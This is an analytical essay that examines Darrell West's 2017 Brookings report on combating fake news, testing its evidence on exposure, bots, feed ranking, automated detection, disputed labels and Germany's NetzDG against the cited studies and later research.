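# Darrell West's 2017 Brookings report "How to combat fake news and disinformation"

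## What did the report say, and whom did it make responsible?

*How to combat fake news and disinformation* is a policy report by the political scientist Darrell West. The Brookings Institution, a nonprofit research organization in Washington, published it on 18 December 2017 with financial support from Facebook. West signed the email announcing it, *How to Combat Fake News* (2017), as Brookings' vice president for Governance Studies and director of its Center for Technology Innovation. The report describes how false stories spread online around the 2016 US presidential election, warns governments against censoring them, and assigns responsibilities to everyone from technology companies to ordinary readers.

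The report came out less than two months after Facebook and Twitter had told Congress about accounts run from Russia during the 2016 campaign. Many belonged to the Internet Research Agency, an organization closely linked to the Russian government, and posed as ordinary Americans. Trust in the press was also falling. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 53 percent in 1997 to 32 percent in 2016. In roughly the five years before the report, reliance on social media for news almost doubled, from 27 to 51 percent. West attributed part of the distrust to fake news. The economists Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), whose study *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* West cites, thought the influence might run both ways, since people who distrust the established press may look for something else to read.

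### Definitions and Pizzagate

West (2017) uses "fake news" for false or misleading accounts from outlets that pose as real media to deceive people. When such efforts become organized and systematic, he calls them disinformation campaigns, and he thinks they can disrupt the politics of whole countries. Allcott and Gentzkow instead define fake news as news articles that are intentionally and verifiably false and could mislead readers. Their definition excludes honest mistakes, politicians' false statements, rumours that did not start with a news article, and conspiracy theories.

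One of the best-known stories of 2016 more or less fits both definitions. A website called WTOE 5 News reported that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and Facebook users shared the story more than a million times. The site disclosed on its "About" page that it published fantasy, but the article had no such warning.

Pizzagate, West's main example, is a worse fit. It was the false claim that a Washington pizzeria, Comet Ping Pong, was hiding sexually abused children and that Hillary Clinton knew about it. Edgar Welch, a North Carolina man who believed it, drove to the capital with an assault weapon to look for the children. West calls the affair an example of disinformation, but by his account it started on Twitter, and he names neither a sham news outlet nor an organizer behind it. Allcott and Gentzkow would have excluded it as a conspiracy theory. It is still good evidence that an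 online falsehood can put people in danger, as are the killings in India that West mentions, which followed false rumours about child abductions. But West needed numbers to show how many Americans came across such stories or believed them.

### The evidence of harm

The numbers West chose measure different things. BuzzFeed's count, which he cites first, measures engagement. The 20 biggest fake election stories drew 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook, against 7.4 million for the top 20 stories from 19 major news sites. Mocking comments count as much as approving ones, and a comparison of 20 stories on each side doesn't show how much fake news people read overall. Allcott and Gentzkow counted 159 million visits to 65 fake news sites in the month around the election and 3 billion to the leading news sites, about 19 times as many. Even on the fake news sites, just under 55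 percent of the articles they sampled were false. Their visit counts miss anyone who read a headline in a Facebook feed without clicking on it.

West overstates Facebook's reach figure of 126 million when he writes that this many users "saw" material from Russian sources. Fortune (2017) gave it as the largest number of people to whom Facebook could have shown the posts, and Facebook's counsel told a Senate hearing that the company's estimates came from modelling rather than actual counts. According to Fox News' *Twitter executive 'troubled' by reports platform was misused*, the figure covers January 2015 to August 2017, which extends nine months past the election, but West uses it as proof that fake content was widespread "during the presidential campaign". It also includes posts from Russian sources whether or not they were false.

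West mistakenly combines two separate Twitter counts when he says that 2,752 Russian accounts tweeted 1.4 million times. The 2,752 were accounts that Twitter had tied to Russia and shut down. The 1.4 million automated election tweets came from a different set of 36,746 accounts, as Business Insider reported from the company's prepared testimony. In January 2018, after West had published, Twitter raised those figures to 50,258 automated accounts and 2.12 million tweets, about one percent of all election tweets in the period.

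Social bots are automated accounts that post, share or reply as if they were people. They matter to West because of amplification, the extra reach that a post gains from bots, sharing or a platform's ranking system. He reports that "an analysis" after the election found that bots played a major role in spreading falsehoods on Twitter. His footnote cites a Washington Post article on Pizzagate, and he quotes a remark by Jonathan Albright, a media scholar at Elon University. Twitter put the share from Russian-linked bots, not counting others, at a third of one percent of the election tweets that people saw.

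West relies on two surveys from the weeks after the vote as evidence that people believed fake news. The polling company Ipsos questioned 3,015 adults for BuzzFeed News, which reported that fake headlines "fool American adults about 75% of the time". That figure covers only headlines people remembered, because Ipsos showed each person three true and three false headlines and asked them to rate only the ones they recalled. About two-thirds of the sample remembered none of the false headlines. The rest gave 1,516 ratings of false headlines, and in 75 percent of these they called the headline somewhat or very accurate. Ipsos showed false headlines about 9,000 times in total, so people both remembered and believed them in roughly one showing out of eight. People called the true headlines they remembered accurate 83 percent of the time, which suggests that people mostly believe whatever they remember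 having read.

West writes that half of the people in the other survey who saw the fake stories believed them, but Allcott and Gentzkow wrote that half of those who *recalled* seeing them did. The difference matters because people also recalled "placebos", false headlines that Allcott and Gentzkow had invented and that had never circulated. Among the 1,208 adults surveyed, about 15 percent recalled a typical fake headline that had circulated, and about 14 percent recalled a typical placebo. In both cases, about 8 percent said that they had seen the headline and had believed it. Most of the apparent memory of fake news may therefore have been false memory, though people will also have forgotten stories that they did see.

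Allcott and Gentzkow measured genuine recall as the gap between recall of fake headlines and recall of placebo headlines, which was 1.2 percentage points before rounding. The average fake story in their survey had 0.386 million Facebook shares, and 0.012 divided by 0.386 gives about 0.03 remembered stories per adult for every million shares. Their database of 156 fake stories had a total of 38 million shares. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate of about 1.14 fake stories seen and remembered by the average American adult. West leaves out both the placebos and this estimate.

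Allcott and Gentzkow declined to judge whether fake news had decided the election. They estimated that if one fake story persuaded people about as well as one television campaign advertisement, the stories in their database moved vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point. They added that a startling story might well persuade more than an advertisement does.

Better evidence on the Russian accounts came five years after the report. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched the Twitter feeds of 1,496 Americans with their survey responses during the 2016 campaign. The Russian posts reached an estimated 32 million US users, but one percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposures. Strong Republicans, who needed little persuading to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many of these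 posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed held about four posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from US politicians and 106 from national news media. Most of the Russian posts appeared in feeds because ordinary people had retweeted them, which supports West's point about amplification but shifts some of the blame from bots to humans.

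Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's opinions, polarization or votes. Their study was observational and covered only one platform, so it can't show what happened on Facebook or what effect the hacking of political emails had. But it does weaken the inference West makes most quickly, from how widely the material spread to how it affected an election.

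### Twelve duties for five parties

Having described the problem, West shares out the work.

| Party | Duties |
|---|---|
| Governments | Encourage independent, professional journalism. Avoid crackdowns on news coverage. Avoid censoring content and making platforms liable for misinformation. |
| News industry | Keep to high-quality journalism that builds trust. Call out fake news and disinformation without legitimizing them. |
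| Technology companies | Invest in technology that finds fake news and identifies it for users. Take no money from fake news makers, and make hoaxes hard to profit from. Strengthen real-name policies and act against fake accounts. |
| Education | Governments should make funding for news literacy a high priority. Teaching matters most for the young. |
| Individuals | Follow a diversity of people and perspectives. Be sceptical about news sources. |

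Two of the three duties West lists under "governments" are things they should not do. He had seen officials accuse reporters of "fake news," and he preferred remedies that kept the state away from content. The only duty that requires government spending is listed under education, and he doesn't say how much to spend. He also assigns no one to check that the other parties carry out their duties.

### Journalists and fact-checkers

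West argued that people living through rapid economic and social change need journalists who are independent of the authorities to help them make sense of it. He was encouraged that many news organizations had gained readers and viewers, but worried that public confidence had dropped.

Allcott and Gentzkow offer an economic argument that West could have used. In their model, news firms can spend money on accuracy, and readers want the truth but also enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. A fake news producer spends nothing on accuracy, has no reputation to protect, and seeks only short-term clicks. It finds an audience because readers can't easily tell it from an honest outlet and because it tells them what they want to hear. Some readers then grow suspicious of honest outlets too, which reduces demand for careful reporting and the incentive to pay for it. If that is right, readers reward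 good journalism only where they can recognize it, so West's advice to the press depends on his advice to schools.

West wants newsrooms to expose falsehoods "without legitimizing them" because, as he argues earlier, people are more likely to accept a claim when trusted sources repeat it. A careless correction can spread the story further. He recommends relying on professional staff and established fact-checkers such as PolitiFact and Snopes. He also cites StopFake, a Ukrainian organization whose researchers check news stories for doctored or misrepresented images and quotes. It had exposed Russian social media posts alleging that Ukrainian forces were committing atrocities in eastern Ukraine or had painted swastikas on their vehicles. West gives no figure for how many people saw StopFake's corrections or changed their minds.

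West also recommends crowdsourcing, but his example doesn't support him. The Guardian had received 450,000 documents about the expenses of British members of parliament and lacked the staff to read them quickly. It put them on a public website and asked readers to sort them into four groups, from "not interesting" to "investigate this". About 20,000 readers went through 170,000 documents in the first 80 hours. That is an impressive way to find news in a large set of documents, but the readers were judging whether documents were interesting, not whether they were fake. BuzzFeed News drew the opposite lesson from the survey that West cites. It thought the survey cast doubt on leaving consumers to separate real news from false.

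### Schools and readers

West wants public money for news literacy, the skill of judging whether a source or story is reliable, above all for people going online for the first time. On young people, he cites Kahne and Bowyer's *Educating for Democracy in a Partisan Age* (2017). He weakens his own case by describing the study's finding as one about "third-party assessments", meaning fact-checkers' verdicts, which the study did not test.

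Kahne and Bowyer showed each of 2,101 people aged 15 to 27 one of six made-up social media posts about taxes and inequality. Some posts argued from accurate data, some from emotion, and some from a false claim, such as that 90 percent of the rich pay no taxes. Of the people whose post agreed with their existing views, 67 percent called it accurate, compared with 39 percent of those whose post disagreed. Whether the post was true made less difference. Among people whose post agreed with their views, 58 percent of those shown the false version called it accurate, compared with 69 percent of those shown the version with real evidence.

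West correctly reports that prior belief outweighed accuracy, but he omits the result that would have helped his case most. Young people who remembered more media literacy teaching at school judged accuracy better, while those who knew more about politics did not. Civic Survey's *Citizenship in a partisan age*, a summary of the same research, adds that young people with no such teaching were as likely to call an inaccurate post accurate as one with factual evidence. However, participants recalled this teaching from school rather than receiving it in the experiment, and those who had it may have differed in other ways.

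Experiments since then mostly support West. In *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, Huang, Jia and Yu (2024) pooled 49 of them, with 81,155 participants. Teaching improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.76 standard deviations (the typical spread of scores in a group) and reduced the sharing of misinformation by 1.04, both large effects. It reduced belief in misinformation by a modest 0.27. Courses of several sessions worked better than single sessions.

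There are doubts about how long the effects of news literacy teaching last and who benefits. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites a review of school programmes on health claims that found mostly short-term gains. It also warns that studies finding no effect may stay unpublished, which would inflate any pooled average. Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024), an evidence brief on the Global South, is more relevant to West's first-time internet users. It advises policymakers to consider additional measures for people with low digital literacy, and cautions that technique alone may change little when a falsehood touches group loyalties or deeply held beliefs. India's rumours about caste and religion are of this kind.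 The brief also found that intensive courses do not necessarily work better than light ones, which is hard to reconcile with the result on multiple sessions. On this evidence, a government would be right to fund news literacy but should not expect it to work equally well everywhere.

West also gives readers some responsibility, advising them to follow a variety of people and perspectives, though he concedes that this isn't foolproof. The advice has some support from Allcott and Gentzkow, who found that people whose social media friends mostly backed the same candidate as they did were more inclined to believe headlines that favored their side. Belief rose by only about 1.5 percentage points for each ten-point rise in the share of like-minded friends, and the link may not be causal. Kahne and Bowyer note that people tend to scrutinize opposing arguments more than ones they agree with, so following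 varied news may teach them less than West hopes.

His other piece of advice, to be sceptical, can lead people to doubt accurate news. In an experiment with American adults, *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* compared a general media literacy lesson with one about health news. The general lesson worked on cancer stories too. The health lesson also made people more suspicious of accurate cancer news, and the researchers concluded that such lessons should include tips on what to trust.

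## What did the report say about algorithms, and did its technical remedies work?

West's account of amplification starts with bots, which post and repost a story, use chosen keywords and reply to influential users until the story trends on Twitter. This activity looks like the work of many people, which makes the story seem credible. Real people then like and share it, which brings more traffic, and it reaches readers far from the original post who take it for fact.

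West's Brookings report barely discusses the software that turns likes into traffic. Platforms rank posts partly by how much engagement they expect, and West doesn't ask whether that favours falsehoods. He blames bots and people chasing advertising income, and treats algorithms mostly as part of the solution. He wants companies to detect hoaxes automatically. He also passes on a suggestion from Kelly Born of the Hewlett Foundation that platforms flag dubious stories or down-rank them, which means showing them to fewer people without deleting them.

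### Bots, people and ranking systems

The case for blaming mainly bots was weak, because ordinary people had retweeted so much of the Russian material. A burst of bot activity may still get a story trending in its first hours, but the human sharing also needs an explanation. Earlier research usually attributes it to the novelty and emotional appeal of false stories.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, looked for a further cause in the ranking software. They rebuilt the recommendation system of X, as Twitter is now called, from code that the company published in 2023. For each post, the system predicts the probability that a user will reply, retweet, like and so on. It multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

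S = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k and wₖ is its weight. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5.

In an invented example, one post has a 2 percent chance of a reply, a 3 percent chance of a retweet and a 10 percent chance of a like, so it scores 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.35. A second post has only a 1 percent chance of a reply, but an 8 percent chance of a retweet and a 30 percent chance of a like. It scores 0.135 + 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.365 and ranks higher, because its higher chances of one-click reactions outweigh its lower chance of a reply.

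That helps unreliable sources if their posts attract mostly quick reactions, as they did in Li and Gao's data from the 2024 US election. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of it for low-credibility sources and 46.4 percent for high-credibility ones. In the simulation, changing the weights did little to close the gap in exposure and sometimes widened it. Adding a threshold did shift exposure away from low-credibility sources, with no loss of engagement. The system held back a post's full amplification until it predicted enough replies and quotes.

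It's a neat result, but it comes from a simulation. Li and Gao also judged posts by the websites they linked to rather than by whether each claim was true. And they treat replies as a sign of careful thought, which may not hold for political posts.

Experiments with real users show that feed ranking matters, though mostly for politics. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional media. It also led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. This may be why switching back to a chronological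 feed had little effect. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms also found no political effects from turning the algorithm off.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment, used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 election. It reported less polarization with no loss of engagement. However, the survey before the inauguration drew 3,739 responses, compared with 16,823 at signup. In controlled experiments, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that rankings increased extremism and polarization when they both rewarded engagement and adapted to the user.

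A plain chronological feed has drawbacks for the platform. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled one and found 1.5 fewer retweets per user on average, although engagement rose in about a third of the runs. In the model, the debate also became less segregated across the whole network, an effect that measurements of individual attitudes could miss.

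None of these results is specifically about false stories. The case that ranking favours falsehoods rests on Li and Gao's simulation and on the audits they cite, which found that X amplified low-credibility content. I think this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Still, ranking is a more likely explanation for false stories' wide reach than bots alone, and West had access to a version of this explanation in 2017.

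### What Wheeler meant by "public interest algorithms"

That version came from Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission until 2017 and then joined Brookings as a visiting fellow. West cites him for the idea that "public interest algorithms" can help identify and publicize fake news. Wheeler's Brookings article, *Using “public interest algorithms” to tackle the problems created by social media*, goes further and blames the platforms' own software, which he says is designed to hold attention and sell advertising and so puts "revenue over veracity". He saw suspicious posts and advertisements as a result of that problem.

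He proposed that platforms let outsiders monitor their feed algorithms through an application programming interface (API), which other companies' software can use to request data. Uber, for example, uses one to get directions from Google Maps without seeing how Google calculates them. Similarly, a platform could reveal some of what goes into its feed algorithm and what comes out, while keeping the algorithm secret and users' data private. Public interest groups could then write programs to track where a post was going and who was behind it, as fast as the platform distributed it.

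West adopted Wheeler's remedy, public interest algorithms, but left out his diagnosis of the problem. He lists the algorithms among the detection tools that social media companies should invest in, although Wheeler wanted them under independent control. Wheeler later went further in *Op-ed* and asked the government to require open APIs. Such a rule would not make platforms liable for what users post, so West could have supported it while still opposing that liability.

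X released its code in 2023, which let Li and Gao examine the ranking formula, but they had to simulate the results because they lacked full access to X's internal records. Wheeler had asked for roughly the reverse, with the formula kept private and some of the inputs and outputs made public.

### Two papers on automatic detection

West supports his claim that fake news detection "can be automated" with two computer science papers from 2017. He overstates both.

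Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, built a dataset called LIAR from 12,836 short statements that PolitiFact editors had rated on a six-category scale from "pants on fire" to "true". Wang trained several programs to predict the ratings and tested them on 1,283 statements not used in training.

| Method | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| Always guess the most common category | 20.8% |
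| Best program using only the words | 27.0% |
| Words plus all details about the speaker and setting | 27.4% |

West gives none of these figures. He quotes Wang's conclusion that adding such details to the text brings "significant improvements", but the improvement over the best text-only program was 0.4 percentage points, or about five more statements classified correctly. On a separate set that Wang used for tuning, adding all the details made the program worse. West also writes that the method compares false assertions with the wording of digital news stories and identifies stories that rely on false information. Wang's programs classified single statements, averaging about 18 words, and did not analyze news stories.

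Wang's task is hard. A program gets no credit for calling a "mostly true" statement "true", and wording is a poor guide to accuracy, as one of the paper's examples shows. Donald Trump said in 2015 that US gross domestic product was "never below zero". PolitiFact rated this "pants on fire" because official statistics showed that growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years, which a program could not learn from the sentence alone. *Evaluation of Fake News Detection with Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models* (2022) put the best published text-only accuracy on the six categories at 34.5 percent.

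Tacchini, Ballarin and colleagues (2017), in *Some Like it Hoax*, ignored the words altogether and looked at who had liked each post. They collected 15,500 Facebook posts from the second half of 2016, with likes from 909,236 users. One of their two methods gives every user a weight, which is positive for people who mostly like reliable posts and negative for people who mostly like hoaxes. To classify a post, the program adds the weights of everyone who liked it to get a total, y, and turns y into a probability that the post is not a hoax:

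p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʸ)

If three people with weights of −1.2, −0.8 and +0.5 like a post, y is −1.5 and p is about 18 percent, so the program classifies the post as a hoax.

The other method starts with a few posts already labelled as hoaxes or non-hoaxes. It uses them to estimate which type each user tends to like, uses those estimates to classify other posts the users liked, and repeats the process. With about 80 labelled posts, it classified the rest with 99.4 percent accuracy, while always guessing "hoax" would have scored 57.6 percent.

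West reports the "over 99 percent" figure correctly but leaves out where the labels came from. The posts came from 18 pages about science and 14 about conspiracy theories. Tacchini and colleagues counted every post on a science page as reliable and every post on a conspiracy page as a hoax, without checking posts individually. The program learned to tell apart two groups of fans that hardly overlapped. Among people who had liked at least two posts, only 5 percent had liked both kinds.

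The researchers tested some of these weaknesses. When they kept only users who had liked both kinds of post, the better method reached 91.6 percent accuracy after training on a tenth of the posts, but fell towards 56 percent with very little training data. On pages left out of the training data, the method based on user weights dropped to between 72 and 79 percent, while the other method stayed at 99 percent.

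No test on those 32 pages could show how the method would handle ordinary news. If a newspaper publishes one false story among hundreds of true ones, much the same people read them all, so likes would do little to pick out the false one. The program also can't classify a post until people have liked it, and the median hoax in the data got only 22 likes. The bots that West worries about could also skew its results by liking posts. West is also wrong to say that the tool can pinpoint sites engaged in fake news. It classified posts, and the researchers had started with a list of pages that someone else had already sorted.

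### Did disputed labels work?

West does better on disputed labels, which warn readers that fact-checkers contest a post's accuracy. He cites two experiments whose results seem to conflict. Brendan Nyhan and his students found that a label cut belief in false news by 10 percentage points, while Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found an improvement of only 3.7 points. West concludes that platforms can't rely on labels alone.

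Both teams asked people to rate the accuracy of headlines on a four-point scale and counted "somewhat" and "very" accurate as belief, but West describes one study's outcome as "believing the false news" and the other's as correctly judging headlines to be false. Both teams also recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, though their designs differed in other ways.

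| | Nyhan's team | Pennycook and Rand's team |
|---|---|---|
| When | May 2017 | July and August 2017 |
| Participants | 2,994 | 5,271 |
| Headlines per person | 6 false, 3 true | 12 false, 12 true |
| False headlines with a label | 4 of 6 | 6 of 12 |
| Label named the fact-checkers | Yes, Snopes and PolitiFact | No |
| News source shown | No | Yes |
| Belief without and with label | 29% and 19% | 22.0% and 18.7% |

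The figures in the last column come from the published version, *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), which reports a drop of 3.3 points. In relative terms, the label reduced belief by about a third in one experiment and by 15 percent in the other, so the gap is real. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) noted in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, the published version of Nyhan's study, that 3.7 points fell outside their margin of error, which ran from 7 to 13. Naming the fact-checkers may have helped, but no one tested that separately.

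Stronger wording seems to help. Clayton and colleagues found that a "Rated false" label cut belief to 16 percent, though neither label measurably changed how likely people said they were to share a headline. When Pennycook and colleagues put a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture and explained beforehand what it meant, the share of false headlines that people would consider sharing fell from 29.8 to 16.1 percent.

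In the same experiment, people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp, up from 29.8 to 36.2 percent, apparently because some of them assumed that fact-checkers had approved these. Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect. They had stamped three-quarters of the false headlines, so the overall sharing rate for false headlines was about 21 percent, still well below 29.8. But if the effects on stamped and unstamped headlines stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase sharing overall. The implied truth effect would probably shrink as stamps became rarer, since people would have less reason to think that someone had checked the rest. Adding "TRUE" stamps to verified headlines removed the effect, but that requires far more work from fact-checkers.

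### Why Facebook dropped the labels

Facebook's "disputed news" labels went live in March 2017 (Morris, 2017, *Facebook ‘Disputed News’ Tag Goes Live*). The company abandoned them on 20 December, two days after Brookings published West's recommendations, and replaced them with Related Articles, which put fact-checkers' reports next to the false story.

Lyons (2017), writing for Facebook in *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*, gave two reasons for the change. Academic research had suggested that a strong image such as a red flag "may actually entrench deeply held beliefs", and in Facebook's own tests people shared false stories less when they saw Related Articles. According to Associated Press' *Facebook changing how it identifies 'fake news' stories* (2017), a label had required two fact-checkers, while the new format needed only one and so could appear sooner. Facebook's designers,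 quoted by the security company Sophos, explained that labels had also been used only for stories rated "false". Related Articles could cover "partly false" and "unproven" stories as well.

The entrenchment argument looks weak. Clayton and colleagues found that labels worked about equally well whether or not a headline suited people's politics, and Pennycook and colleagues found that labels worked better on headlines that people were politically inclined to believe. Facebook's test results may have justified the change, but the company gave outsiders little way to check them. In October, Nyhan had complained in *New NYT* that the public knew little about the labels' effects beyond an email telling fact-checkers that labelled articles got 80 percent fewer impressions.

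Lyons gives the same figure, 80 percent, for the traffic that stories typically lose when Facebook demotes them. If that is right, down-ranking, which West mentions in half a sentence, may account for much of the apparent success of labelling.

### Notes, AI and advertising income

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and adopt Community Notes, a system X already used. Users write notes and rate each other's, and a note appears publicly only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. West had asked companies to find fake news through "algorithms and crowdsourcing", and Community Notes is closer to what he had in mind than the Guardian's expenses project.

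Agreement takes time, however, and Tacchini and colleagues cite research showing that the spread of hoaxes peaks in the first two hours. Professional fact-checks have a similar problem. A policy paper from the French observatory De Facto cites a study in which fact-checks reduced sharing of false content by 45 percent, but also consistent evidence that they can't undo the change in beliefs from first seeing a false story. A late note may slow a post's spread, but it won't do much for people who have already read the post. Notes could also produce an implied truth effect, since most posts will never get a note.

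The LIAR results now look dated because current AI models can search for the growth figures and compare them with what Trump said, much as PolitiFact did. Wang's programs had only the statement and a few facts about the speaker. West's hope for automated checking is therefore more reasonable now than it was on the evidence he had in 2017. A new hoax is still hard to check, because in its first hours there may be nothing reliable to compare it with.

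Platforms can also reduce the sharing of misinformation without deciding what is false or relying on fact-checkers. According to research used in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, prompts that remind people to consider accuracy had a small effect, cutting intentions to share misinformation by about 10 percent, and a negligible effect on intentions to share mainstream news.

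West's other technical remedy was to cut off the money. People in Macedonia had reported earning a lot from false election stories. He wanted advertising networks to stop paying for such traffic, and publishers to drop networks that refused. He gives no evidence that this would work. Lyons claims that an 80 percent loss of traffic "destroys the economic incentives" for hoaxes. Such a loss must hurt, but a made-up story costs almost nothing to write and may earn most of its income before a fact-checker gets to it. Lost income also wouldn't have deterred the Internet Research Agency, which wanted political influence. For commercial hoaxes, down-ranking and refusing to place advertisements are still the most promising of West's technical remedies, because they don't depend on readers noticing a warning or believing it.

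## How was the report received, and do its legal advice and its funding stand up?

The report's influence is hard to trace, and it is unclear how often scholars, journalists and parliaments have cited it. Someone forwarded West's announcement email to a public mailing list. A copy of the Brookings text from March 2018 sits on a computer science website at the University of California, Santa Barbara, apparently in the papers of William Wang, whose LIAR dataset West cites. Someone also posted the report on NowComment, a group annotation website, where it has no comments. Direct published criticism is hard to find too, which could mean that readers agreed with West or that few of them examined his argument closely.

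West's position on the law was a common one. In *Stemming the Tide of Fake News*, Sanders, Jones and Liu (2020) also argue that government regulation of fake news conflicts with free expression, and they prefer industry self-regulation and media literacy. But they concede that piecemeal private efforts seem too weak to counter the fake news industry. West's alternatives to regulation may also fall short, since the evidence for several of them is weak.

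### The case against platform liability

West gives three reasons against holding online platforms legally responsible for what their users post. Falsehood and hate are hard to define, so laws against them threaten legitimate speech. Companies that face fines will err toward removing too much. And when democracies restrict speech, they give authoritarian governments a precedent.

As West describes them, only one of his four main examples, Germany, is about platform liability. Egyptian authorities arrested an Al Jazeera producer for "broadcasting fake news" after the network criticized military conscription. Indonesia set up an agency to monitor online news. In the Philippines, Senator Joel Villanueva proposed up to five years in prison for people who publish or distribute fake news. These cases show that officials can use the term "fake news" against their critics. A government that jails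 reporters would probably misuse power over platforms too, but West does not make that argument explicitly.

Later research supports West on definitions. Roudik, Rodriguez-Ferrand and colleagues (2019), in *Initiatives to Counter Fake News in Selected Countries*, compared 15 countries for the Law Library of Congress and found no common definition of fake news. The countries with broad definitions usually ranked low for freedom of speech. Malaysia's 2018 act covered any news "wholly or partly false". Mchangama and Fiss (2019), in *The Digital Berlin Wall*, a study for the Danish think tank Justitia, describe a man convicted under the act after he posted a video claiming that police had taken 50 minutes to respond to a shooting. The police said they had taken eight minutes.

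That is a strong objection to banning false news in general, but a weaker one to a law like Germany's, which covered only existing crimes.

### What Germany's law required

West writes that Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) "forces digital platforms to delete hate speech and misinformation". The law itself, the Bundestag's *Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017), differs from his account in several ways.

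| | West's description | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Hate speech and misinformation | Content that meets the definition of a listed crime, such as incitement to hatred, insult or defamation |
| Deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours if "manifestly unlawful", otherwise usually seven days |
| Reason for a fine | Not deleting content | Failing to run a proper complaints procedure, publish reports, train staff and so on |
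| Maximum fine | $57 million | €5 million, or €50 million for a company |

The last figure depends on a second law, which covers regulatory offences. The free-expression organization ARTICLE 19 (2017) explained that this law allows a tenfold increase. West is about right on the size of the fine.

His mistake about misinformation matters more. A false statement broke the law only if it was also a crime, as some defamation is. If that depended on whether a factual claim was false, the platform could take longer than seven days and ask the user to comment. The 24-hour deadline was therefore least likely to apply to the disputed facts that worried West. Before the authorities could fine a platform for failing to remove unlawful content, they were supposed to get a court to rule that the content was unlawful.

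West may have erred by relying on criticism of the bill. The two advocacy groups he cites wrote in April and June 2017, before parliament approved the law on 30 June. He also gives "defamation of the state" as an example of an unclear category, but the law does not list the section of the criminal code on disparaging the state.

Other objections apply even when the law is read correctly. Human Rights Watch (2018) called it vague and overbroad, and said users had no judicial oversight or right of appeal when a company removed their posts. Whether a post is insulting or defamatory also depends heavily on context. In the first half of 2019, according to Mchangama and Fiss, people reporting content to Facebook under the law gave insult as the reason 370 times and incitement to hatred 160 times. A Facebook lawyer told them of a complaint about a comment on dirty towels at a gym. The lawyer had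 an interest in making the law look silly, but the figures also suggest that people often used it to report insults.

### Did companies remove too much?

The law required large platforms to publish reports every six months. West doesn't mention this requirement, which doesn't involve deleting anything. Most of the evidence on his second premise comes from these reports. The figures below, for January to June 2020, are from Mchangama and Alkiviadou (2020), in *The Digital Berlin Wall*, the sequel to Justitia's first study.

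| Platform | Items or complaints | Removals | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 6,038 | 2,308 | 38% |
| YouTube | 388,824 | 90,814 | 23% |
| Twitter | 765,715 | 122,302 | 16% |

Companies did not delete everything that users reported. A Counter Extremism Project study (2019) found no pattern of "take down, ask later" in the early figures, which showed that Facebook removed 21.2 percent of reported content and Twitter 10.8 percent. Germany's justice minister said in 2020 that there was no evidence of lawful posts being blocked.

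But a low removal rate doesn't show whether platforms deleted too many legal posts. If a platform removes 16 of 100 reported posts and 10 of those 16 were legal, most of its removals were wrong even though it left most of the posts up. To measure over-removal, researchers need to see the deleted posts, which the platforms didn't publish.

The reports also leave out most deletions, because platforms usually remove posts for breaking their own rules rather than national law. Facebook's removals for hate speech rose from 2.5 million in the first quarter of 2018 to 9.6 million in the first quarter of 2020. Mchangama and Alkiviadou suspect that pressure from the German law and others modeled on it led companies to enforce their rules more strictly. That's plausible, but the figures are global, and Facebook's software was improving at the same time. The share of deleted hate speech that the software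 found before any user complained rose from 38 percent in early 2018 to 94.5 percent by mid-2020.

Researchers who later studied deleted comments wrote in Tech Policy Press that most of the comments that had disappeared from social media in Germany, France and Sweden were legal. This supports West's fear that companies remove lawful speech, but not his explanation, since it doesn't show that fines caused the deletions. Companies delete plenty of lawful speech under their own rules, and would still do so if every government took his advice.

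### Did other governments copy Germany?

West's warning about precedent has held up better. Mchangama and Fiss point out that the Philippine bill he discusses cites the German law in its preface. West missed this, though it was the best evidence available for his argument. In 2018 Malaysia's communications minister defended the country's act by saying that Germany had its own "anti-fake news law", which is close to West's own misreading. Singapore cited the German law before adopting its rules on online falsehoods. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Germany revisits influential internet law as amendment raises privacy implications* (2020) adds that Turkey's 2020 social media law followed the German example.

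Justitia's total of at least 25 countries, plus the European Union, should be treated with more caution. Of the 11 countries that Mchangama and Alkiviadou added in 2020, four had referred to the German law, two had drawn on Singapore's law, which cited Germany's, and five had no direct link. One of those five, Indonesia, had moved from monitoring news to fining platforms that carried "false news" or other restricted content. West might have feared such a change, but no document connects it to Germany.

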